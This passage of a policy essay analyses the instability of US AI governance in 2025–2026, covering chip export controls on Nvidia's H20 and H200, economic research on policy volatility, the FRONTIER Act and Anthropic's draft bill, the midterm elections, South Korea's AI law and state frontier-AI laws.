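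The investment analogy works when each decision-maker handles a separate share of the work. Fifty states that each choose how to use AI in their own schools spread their risks roughly as an investor does. But when five federal departments can each restrict the same AI developer, the risk isn't spread, because the developer bears the consequences of all five decisions.

### Evidence from many countries

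Economists have tested some of these ideas on government budgets, where policy changes are easy to measure. In *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, Henisz (2000) measured political constraints using the number of independent branches with veto power and the spread of preferences across and within them. This measure helped to explain differences in growth between countries.

*Political Institutions and Policy Volatility* (Henisz 2004) is the closest thing to a direct test of the divided veto. It compared two measures of checks and balances across nine types of fiscal policy. Government spending and revenue fluctuated less in countries where checks and balances limited policymakers' discretion, which supports the theory.

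Fatás and Mihov (2003), in *The Case for Restricting Fiscal Policy Discretion*, studied 91 countries and found that governments using fiscal policy aggressively made their economies less stable. Each percentage point of extra output volatility this caused lowered growth by more than 0.8 percentage points. Political constraints largely explained which governments used fiscal policy more prudently.

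Fatás and Mihov's later study, *Policy Volatility, Institutions, and Economic Growth* (2013), covered 93 countries. For each country, they estimated how government consumption normally moves with economic output, then measured policy volatility by the size of the movements left over. This measure is close to the definition used here, which is changes that circumstances do not explain.

An increase of one standard deviation in this measure, a typical difference between countries, lowered long-term growth by about 0.74% in the estimates that followed countries over time. In the comparison between countries, the reduction was more than one percentage point. If growth were one percentage point lower every year, an economy would be about a quarter smaller after 30 years than it would otherwise have been.

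Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2002), in *Institutional Causes, Macroeconomic Symptoms*, gave a reason to doubt that policy itself causes economic instability. They compared former colonies, using the death rates of European colonists more than a century earlier to isolate the effect of institutions. Where death rates were high, Europeans tended not to settle and were more likely to set up institutions for extracting wealth. These societies later had more volatile economies and more crises. Once Acemoglu and colleagues accounted for institutions, economic policies such as government spending and inflation explained little of the difference.

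Fatás and Mihov partly agreed. In an earlier version of their paper, also called *Policy Volatility, Institutions and Economic Growth*, they confirmed that the level of inflation or government spending is mostly a proxy for institutions, but found that policy volatility had a strong effect of its own. The two sets of findings are compatible, since a country's spending can be high but steady.

This evidence does not show that a new veto would steady American AI policy. Countries with strong checks tend to differ from others in wealth, history and dependence on oil or other commodities, and no statistical method accounts for all of these differences. Causation may also run the other way, because checks on power survive more easily in a stable country. Fatás and Mihov used instrumental variables, outside factors meant to isolate the effect of policy volatility on growth, but this works only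 if those factors affect growth only through volatility.

The measure of volatility can also count responses to events as volatility. A government that suddenly raises spending for a war looks volatile if the measure accounts only for economic output. A count of changes to American AI policy in 2026 would likewise exaggerate volatility if it didn't account for Anthropic's Mythos.

Accountability may matter more than vetoes. Satyanath, Hicken and Sergenti (2005), in *Political Institutions and Economic Performance*, noted that researchers had come to emphasise obstacles to policy change, especially when explaining how governments respond to economic shocks. Their study also considered accountability. A leader who expects to lose office over a bad decision has a reason to be careful even if no one can veto it.

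The biggest limitation of these studies for AI policy is that they rate whole countries. The United States has unusually strong constraints on legislation, yet its AI policy changed abruptly because so little of it was in statutes. Findings about budgets, which Congress must approve, have little bearing on letters that one department can send by itself.

### Deadlock, turf disputes and the easiest regulator

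The usual objection to dividing veto power is that it leads to deadlock. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the standard view that countries with more veto players can commit to a policy more firmly but adapt it less easily, and notes that scholars tend to take this trade-off for granted. Bodies that expect to work together for years can reduce the trade-off by agreeing in advance on what they will do in an emergency.

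The effect of vetoes depends as much on where they apply as on how many there are. In the June episode, one department could start the restriction on Anthropic's models, and several could keep it going. This arrangement has the drawbacks of both concentrated and divided power, because mistakes are easy to make and hard to correct.

The opposite arrangement looks better. Any one department could impose a short pause, which would end automatically unless other bodies agreed to extend it. If each of the five departments would respond to a real emergency with probability 0.6, at least one would act 99% of the time, assuming independence. Two other bodies, approving with probability 0.8 each, would extend the pause in 64% of those cases. The departments would still cause two unwarranted surprises a year, but if each body approved extending those with probability 0.5, only one every two years would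 be extended. The rules would have to prevent a department from evading the time limit by declaring one pause after another.

Dividing the power to initiate policy leads to turf disputes and contradictory instructions, and overlapping powers are very common. Fifteen federal agencies have roles in food safety and twelve deal with exports, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship.

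To address these problems, Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, recommended better coordination through duties to consult, formal agreements between agencies and joint policymaking. They argued that merging agencies or removing some of their functions would not solve the problems. A duty to consult is weaker than a veto, since the agency can still act after hearing objections, but it might prevent some careless decisions. If it halved each department's chance of causing a surprise in the worked example, the chance of at least one surprise in a quarter would fall from 0.41 to 0.23.

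Agencies already coordinate a good deal. According to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, the average American law gives powers to almost three agencies, and most joint policymaking is voluntary. Voluntary cooperation is flexible and takes little effort, but it is a poor safeguard against an erratic leader, who can appoint department heads with no interest in continuing it.

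Overlap can also let companies choose the easiest regulator. In 2007 Countrywide Financial, a large American mortgage lender, changed its legal status to come under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress voted to abolish the office three years later, after the financial crisis. An AI developer has less choice, because it cannot avoid export controls by switching regulators, but it can still look for the most sympathetic official, as several executives reportedly did before Trump cancelled the May executive order.

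These problems make a single AI authority attractive. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of other international bodies to consider whether international AI governance should be centralised. They concluded that a central organisation would have advantages in efficiency and political power, but could be slow and brittle, and might struggle to attract members if its rules were strict. They thought much would depend on its design, and that someone should monitor whether a fragmented system was organising itself or failing.

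A national agency can compel companies to take part, so the membership problem largely disappears domestically. Brittleness becomes more worrying under an erratic president, because if one agency holds all the government's powers over AI, a president who controls it can redirect them all with a single appointment.

### Concentrated power in China

China's treatment of its technology companies is a useful test of whether concentrating power makes policy steadier. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who wrote *High Wire* about Chinese technology regulation, found repeated cycles of easing and tightening. In The Strategist's interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she said the largest firms had built up so much market power that later attempts to change the market would be extremely difficult.

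The government then cracked down on them, in a campaign that The Wire China dates to 2020–2022. In November 2020, for example, regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The crackdown cost technology firms more than $1 trillion in market value, according to Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More…*. Zhang told the publication that the crackdown had few if any benefits. She said it had not brought in new competitors, seemed to have strengthened the established firms, and had badly damaged investors' confidence.

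Zhang summed up the Chinese system as hierarchy, volatility and fragility. The worked example suggests one way hierarchy could produce volatility. When officials at every agency watch the same leaders, they have little reason to restrain an industry those leaders favour. Once the leaders change their minds, every agency has a reason to act at the same time. Companies then see long quiet periods followed by very large shocks, as when the five departments respond to one signal.

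This is one country's experience, and nobody can observe how a less centralised China would have treated the same firms. Some tightening was probably justified, given the firms' market power, and share prices reflect many things besides regulation. But the case is enough to refute the claim that concentrating power reliably produces steady policy.

Zhang's interviewer at The Strategist noted that Chinese regulators were being lax about AI to give domestic firms an advantage over American and European ones. If the earlier cycle is any guide, this leniency may not last.

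Parts of the American executive branch work similarly, as the civilian agencies' quick response to Trump's February post about Anthropic showed. Anthropic, however, could go to a judge the president could not dismiss. Chinese technology companies had little prospect of stopping the crackdown that way.

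## What do policy reversals cost, and can unpredictability help?

China's technology crackdown badly damaged investors' confidence. Economists explain that abrupt policy changes can do this anywhere because a company that fears a reversal has a reason to wait before it invests. The delay is costly even if the reversal never comes. In AI policy, the best evidence comes from export controls on chips, because the American government has changed them repeatedly since 2025 and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reports its results every quarter.

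### Why uncertainty delays investment

Suppose a project costs 100. It returns 130 if policy holds and 60 if the government reverses it, and the chance of a reversal is 0.4. The expected return is 0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 60 = 102, so investing now has an expected profit of 2.

The company could instead wait a year and invest only if the policy has held. It would then have a 60% chance of gaining 30 and would otherwise gain nothing, for an average gain of 18. At a discount rate of 10%, that is worth 16.4 today. Waiting is much better, even though investing now would be profitable on average. With no risk of reversal, investing now would be worth 30 and waiting 27.3, so the company would invest immediately.

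With these returns, waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of a reversal exceeds about 6%.

The result assumes that the company cannot get its money back and that a year's delay is the only downside of waiting. If the company could sell the project for 100 after a reversal, investing now would be worth 18, slightly more than waiting. If rivals would take enough customers during that year to cut the return from 130 to below about 104, the company should invest immediately despite the risk.

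The same reasoning supports laws that make reversals harder. A permitting bill that Congress passed on 1 December 2026 limits the government's power to revoke permits granted by earlier administrations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026).

### Measuring policy uncertainty

Baker, Bloom and Davis built the best-known measure of policy uncertainty in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016). They counted articles in ten leading American newspapers that mention uncertainty, the economy and at least one policy term, such as "Congress", "regulation" or "White House". They divided each count by the newspaper's total number of articles that month, put the ten newspapers on a common scale and set the average for 1985–2009 at 100.

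To check the method, trained students read 12,000 articles and judged whether each discussed uncertainty about economic policy. An index based on their judgements had a correlation of 0.86 with the automated one in quarterly data. The automated index also seems to measure uncertainty rather than the amount of political news. Newspapers ran more than 8,000 articles about the government shutdowns of 1995–96, but only 1% of them mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and the index did not spike.

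When policy uncertainty rose, companies that sold more to the government cut investment and hiring more than others. For the whole country, a rise as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 preceded falls of about 6% in investment, 1.1% in industrial production and 0.35% in employment. Baker and colleagues warned that these results are not necessarily causal, because governments change policy in response to the economy. A recession could both reduce investment and make it harder to predict what the government will do.

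The choice of articles also affects the results. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) used a language model to identify relevant articles, which brought in more routine policy coverage than a keyword search does. In the combined index, the usual link between higher uncertainty and lower share returns disappeared, but it remained for articles with a negative tone.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (September 2026) used financial news to track four kinds of AI risk, including policy, and estimated how strongly each company's shares respond to each. Companies whose shares were more exposed to the policy measure invested more, even after accounting for their industry and other characteristics. This may be because companies with large investment plans have more to gain from clear AI policy. The results help identify which companies are exposed, but they don't show how much uncertainty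 has reduced investment.

### The diffusion rule

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2025, in its final days, the Biden administration extended licensing worldwide through the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and controlled the weights of some AI models. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could obtain a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. Companies from most other countries could get authorisation only for specified locations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

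The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, Kharon reported. Commerce promised a replacement "in the future". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* described possible replacements ranging from stricter licensing worldwide to narrow controls on places where smugglers operate. That range would have made it hard to plan a data centre in Southeast Asia.

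Commerce also left the old rule formally in place for another eighteen months while telling officials not to enforce it. Because the rule had restated some earlier guidance, companies could not be sure which parts still applied. Commerce did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that a licence requirement from 2023 still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

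A new administration can reasonably drop its predecessor's rule. The long wait for a replacement probably created more uncertainty than the reversal itself.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within American limits on sales to China. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). In August the government added the condition that it receive about 15% of the revenue.

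On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. The government would take 25% this time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials would now consider applications case by case instead of presuming that they should refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the main conditions:

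- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States.
- Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

The testing requirement brought the chips onto American soil, where the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff.

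There was a reasonable case for selling the H200, which was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, and those stayed off limits. Chinese companies had worked harder on their own chips since the first American controls, and Huawei's Ascend 910C had made significant progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Supporters hoped that access to American chips would weaken the incentive to replace them. If Huawei's progress changed officials' minds, they reversed the policy in response to new evidence. That explanation works less well for the H20, which the government banned and allowed again within three months.

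Nvidia still could not count on sales, because Beijing had its own policy. Chinese companies had ordered about two million H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion, when officials restricted purchases to special cases such as university research. A source told Reuters that the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", according to *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) from the technology news site BGR. Nvidia stopped making the chip. In March, Chinese authorities reportedly approved imports and Nvidia restarted production, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026).

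By May, Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but the companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) cites a Reuters report that unspecified changes on the American side had prompted the guidance. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

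American departments also disagreed about the buyers. By 11 May Commerce had approved the sale of 879,868 chips, out of more than 3.4 million requested, to companies with Chinese ties. These included 150,000 for Tencent, which had been on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military since January 2025. Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to the list in February 2026, withdrew the list, and included them again in June. Commerce approved sales to all three in between.

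### The position in December 2026

In November 2026 American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over the possible diversion of restricted chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict the company, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

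Within days Commerce issued a rule on remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre abroad instead of buying chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users. It finally removed most of the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

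Commerce said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took this as a sign of disagreement between departments. The rule also departed from Commerce's earlier advice on remote access, and Commerce had supported a bill in Congress that would give it the power to restrict such access. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, with public comments to follow. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

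On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, including those Washington had approved. It gave no reason. So in early December a company could still apply to sell H200s to China, but Nvidia was not selling any and Beijing was limiting imports.

Nobody can be sure how long this will last. Bessent said older chips needed no further restrictions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in a television interview that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, in two or three years. Meanwhile, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, another would require a way to track exported chips, and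 the third would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

Commentators disagree about whether this amounts to volatility. Morrison Foerster saw a clear trend towards tighter controls since 2022, though "in fits and starts". Reddie (2026) wrote in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that controls had swung from one extreme to the other. The tightening trend fits Nvidia's best chips, which China could not buy at any point in this period, while the swings fit the older chips, which are the ones Nvidia was making for Chinese customers.

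### Measured and asserted costs

Some of the costs appear in company accounts, while others are forecasts or predictions without a figure.

| Cost | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| H20 chips and materials that Nvidia could not sell | $4.5 billion | Nvidia's results for the quarter ending April 2025 |
| H200 chips held in Hong Kong | About 600,000 in November 2026 | Press reports; Beijing had not let them in |
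| Nvidia sales lost to the November rule | $44–62 billion in 2027 | Forecast by the investment bank Jefferies; Nvidia expects no effect on revenue |
| AI investment delayed by uncertainty | No figure | Inferred from theory and other industries |
| Allies buying less American AI | No figure | Predictions and political statements |

Only some of the measured losses come from unpredictability. A steady ban on chip sales to China would also have cost Nvidia revenue, and the ban's supporters would consider that loss justified by national security. Unpredictability adds the losses that a company could have avoided with more notice. The $4.5 billion charge is the clearest example, since Nvidia had made a special chip for a market that the U.S. government then closed. The chips in Hong Kong are a less clear example, because the Chinese government was at least as responsible as the U.S. government.

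The forecast for 2027 shows how much a company's losses depend on whether it has other customers. Jefferies estimated the sales Nvidia might lose, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the backlog of orders for its newest chips was large enough to replace them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). In terms of the worked example, Nvidia can recover most of its investment because it can sell to someone else, while a data centre in Malaysia built for Chinese customers has fewer alternatives.

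China once provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue. In the quarter ending October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips there from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, Financial Express reported. That was about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026). Much of the fall in China's share would probably have happened under steady restrictions too, and some of it reflects Nvidia's fast growth elsewhere.

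### Allies and "tech sovereignty"

In June 2026, the order against Anthropic's models cut off users abroad without warning, which gave foreign governments their own reason to worry. The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met in France the following week. Axios reported that a major theme of the summit was countries' need for "tech sovereignty", meaning that they would not have to rely on American companies. Leaders also knew that they could not ignore the best models and use only domestic ones.

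Warnings of this kind began well before June. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025), written a few weeks into Trump's term, said predictability in American technology policy was at an "all-time low" and urged Britain and the EU to take the lead on AI safety, but it offered no measure of predictability. Talk at a summit is also weak evidence of lost business. Much stronger evidence would be contracts moved to other suppliers, or a falling American share of foreign governments' AI spending.

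Some of this demand for independence would exist under any president, since a country that relies on foreign suppliers for an important technology has reason to want an alternative. Abrupt decisions make the risk of that reliance easier to see, and they probably make it easier for politicians to win support for funding domestic AI.

### Why AI investment boomed anyway

Investment in data centres appears to have grown since 2025, even though uncertainty might be expected to delay it. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $39 billion in the quarter when the government halted H20 exports, and about $109 billion in the quarter ending October 2026.

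The second assumption in the worked example offers an explanation. AI companies believe they could lose their place in the market if they delay by a year, so they invest even when a reversal is quite likely. Policy was also steadier on data centres in the United States, where most of the money went. The administration consistently wanted companies to build them, even as it kept changing its mind about who could buy older chips in China.

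AI investment boomed despite policy uncertainty, though it might have grown even more under steadier policy. Uncertainty may also have led companies to choose safer locations or products that were easier to sell elsewhere, but nobody has measured either effect well.

Governments also benefit from flexibility when technology moves quickly. A fixed limit on chip performance will eventually cover hardware that is no longer advanced, and Kessler defended the H200 decision by arguing that controls should evolve with technology. But a government can be flexible without being unpredictable. Commerce could, for example, publish a rule that it will reconsider any chip once it is a set number of generations behind the best. Trump's remark about selling Blackwell chips in two or three years came close to this, but companies can't plan much around a remark in an interview.

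### Can unpredictability win concessions?

Some people defend unpredictability as a bargaining tool. Carrying out a large threat often hurts the side that made it, so an opponent may not believe a leader who seems to weigh consequences carefully. According to the "madman theory", associated with Richard Nixon and with the strategists Daniel Ellsberg and Thomas Schelling, a leader with a reputation for acting regardless of the consequences may be more convincing, whether or not that reputation is accurate.

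A threat works only if it comes with a promise not to carry it out if the other side gives in. Suppose China would lose 20 units by conceding and 100 if the threatened measure were imposed. If Beijing expects the measure with probability 0.5 when it refuses and never when it concedes, conceding avoids an expected loss of 50 in exchange for a loss of 20, so Beijing should concede. If it expects the measure with probability 0.4 even after conceding, conceding avoids an expected loss of only 10, and Beijing should refuse. Unpredictability can raise the probability of the measure both after a refusal and after a concession. To win the concession, the leader needs a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be damaging or legally difficult.

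Research gives the theory limited support. *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2021) compared leaders with and without a reputation for madness. It found that such a reputation made it harder to deter challenges in general, and that in crises it sometimes hurt but could help under certain conditions. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023), which reported five survey experiments, was more favourable. It found that perceived madness gave leaders limited advantages against foreign opponents but did them significant political harm at home. Both studies concern military threats and crises, so they are only a rough guide to disputes over chips.

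The best example from export controls is a deal made in November 2025. On 29 September the United States issued the affiliates rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses they own by half or more. On 9 October China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals needed to make electronics and weapons. After Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, the United States suspended its rule for a year and China suspended its controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

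This shows that export controls can be useful in a bargain, but it's weak evidence that unpredictability helps. Each side gave up a specific measure in return for another, and the American suspension had a fixed end date. China also announced its controls ten days after the American rule took effect, so the rule may have helped provoke the measure that the United States then had to bargain to remove.

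The November 2026 rule gave Beijing a different kind of uncertainty. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Chinese officials saw divisions within the administration behind the new restrictions, which gave them a reason to stay close to Trump (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). Those divisions may give the president some leverage as the friendlier side, but they also make his promises less valuable, because other officials or Congress may act against them. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after losing the midterm elections.

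Opponents can also use unpredictability as a tactic. Some observers thought Beijing kept its January restrictions on Nvidia's H200 chip vague to preserve flexibility in trade talks. Nvidia and its Chinese customers then had to plan around unpredictable policy from both Washington and Beijing.

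## Can Congress, states, courts and foreign regulators hold AI policy steady?

Companies can plan more easily when a president cannot change the rules alone. Congress, the states, the courts and foreign regulators all make or enforce such rules, but each covers only part of AI policy. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on AI safety, so the main binding safety rules for frontier developers came from California and the European Union.

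### How long orders and statutes last

Presidents later revoked or changed half of the executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript by the political scientist Sharece Thrower, found that they revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders counted more than once. New presidents make many of these changes. In their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders and Obama revoked nine of Bush's.

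Individual orders vary widely around that average. Many revocations only clear out old orders. In 1986 Ronald Reagan cancelled more than 360 at once, all of which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. An order on a subject that divides the parties is presumably at much greater risk, as Biden's AI order was.

Thrower also found that presidents were less likely to alter orders when they faced an opposing or cohesive Congress, or high public disapproval. Both effects were stronger for revocations than for amendments. Even a deadlocked Congress can hold hearings or obstruct a president's nominees, often through a single committee. But Thrower's data end in 2013 and cover only formal orders, so they provide little evidence about a president who cancels an order three hours before signing it, or a department that acts by letter.

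A statute lasts longer than an executive order because a president cannot repeal it without Congress. But a president can still leave it unenforced, since federal departments do most of the enforcing. A statute is more stable if state attorneys general or private citizens can enforce it too.

When policy is durable, its mistakes last too. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) warns that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect, and that governments are bad at predicting where a technology will go. The personal computer, for example, made the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. The paper favors giving governments expertise, information and flexible legal powers, and leaving detailed rules for later. This is sensible advice for a careful government, but flexible powers are also the easiest for an erratic leader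 to misuse.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It began in June as part of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By mid-September, none had reached the House floor.

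The act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that grow with the developer's size. All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large ones would also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and undergo an annual audit. The very largest, those with revenue above $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, would hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety continuously. State attorneys general could enforce many of these duties alongside the Justice Department, so enforcement could continue even if a president lost interest in the law.

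The emergency section bears most directly on erratic leadership. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The secretary would have to state what the company must do to get the order lifted, and would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. The company could then go to court.

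These rules would have improved on the June order against Anthropic's models, which applied "until further notice". Amazon's jailbreak would probably not have met the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers help with cyber weapons only if that help is not otherwise publicly available. But federal officials would have to use the act only when restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a different ground, the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future secretary could do the same and send another is-informed letter.

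The same official could also renew an order indefinitely by making new findings, without first getting the consent of a judge or another body.

Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the bill as flexible because it licenses outside assessors instead of writing technical standards into law. The bill is less flexible about which models it covers, because the new under secretary for AI security could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but, going by the summary, could not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

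### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices its own bill. The two bills set similar thresholds for catastrophe but distribute power differently.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
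| Other federal agencies | Could not act on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk | Could not halt a model's development, release or internal use |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed by the government | Registered with the government |
| Power to write detailed rules | Strong | Very little |
| State laws | Blocks new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides state rules on the same three subjects |

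Critics disliked the trade. thezvi argued in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic seemed more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce rules against anyone. The post also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock did see a case for the weaker powers, because rulemaking and emergency shutdowns are the easiest provisions for a president who dislikes a particular AI company to abuse.

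Requiring a judge's consent would stop some unwarranted shutdowns but delay some necessary ones, the same trade-off as in the earlier worked example. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this requirement, since it lost its best models for 18 days to an order that no judge had approved. Its draft also seems to close more of the gap left by the FRONTIER Act. The short pause suggested earlier would be a compromise, with a judge deciding whether to extend it.

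Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and that the company would revise that part, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). AI was part of the reason. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

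The new Democratic majorities still cannot make law alone. Ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican House members if everyone votes. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill with new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

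His opposition may be negotiable, given that he signed the White House accord two weeks later. Some senior Republicans also want a law. In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Congress can also attach AI provisions to a bill it has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill. In January 2021 it overrode Trump's veto of that bill, the only override of his first term.

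The election may have made a bipartisan bill harder to write. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still had no consensus on the core ideas for a final bill or on whether it should override state law.

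Congress can conduct oversight without the president's signature, so oversight will probably change first. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena officials and companies, and they have promised to investigate chip exports. If Lutnick had expected to explain the Anthropic letter to a hostile committee within weeks, he might have written down better reasons for it. But hearings cannot lift a restriction, and some lawmakers use them mainly to attack the other party.

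### South Korea's AI law and the fall of a president

South Korea offers a harder test of whether a legislature can keep working while the executive is in crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. The National Assembly voted within hours to end it, and impeached him on 14 December. It passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously on 26 December, and impeached the acting president the next day.

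The law survived all of this. A second acting president's government promulgated it in January 2025, the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April, and voters elected Lee Jae-myung of the rival party in June. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after promulgation, as the Assembly had intended. Four people exercised presidential powers in South Korea during that year, but companies still had more warning of the act than Anthropic's customers had of the June order.

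But the Assembly did most of the work before the crisis. Legislators had merged 19 bills, and the science committee had approved the result a week before martial law. Both main parties wanted the law, and the Assembly has only one chamber. The case shows that a legislature can finish a bill during an executive crisis if the parties already agree on it, but it is much weaker evidence that they can reach agreement during one.

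The legislature set the duties and their start date, but the executive kept a good deal of control. The act left many details to a presidential decree, and Lee's new government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

American legislators have had less agreement to build on, but they could still follow South Korea's sequence by settling a bill's text while relations with the White House are bad and passing it when they get the chance.

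### Three state laws

States have moved faster than Congress. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counts one state AI law enacted by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Most of these laws concern particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes, but three deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers | Distinctive feature |
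|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days (24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury), protect whistleblowers | The first of the three |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | A 72-hour deadline for incident reports |
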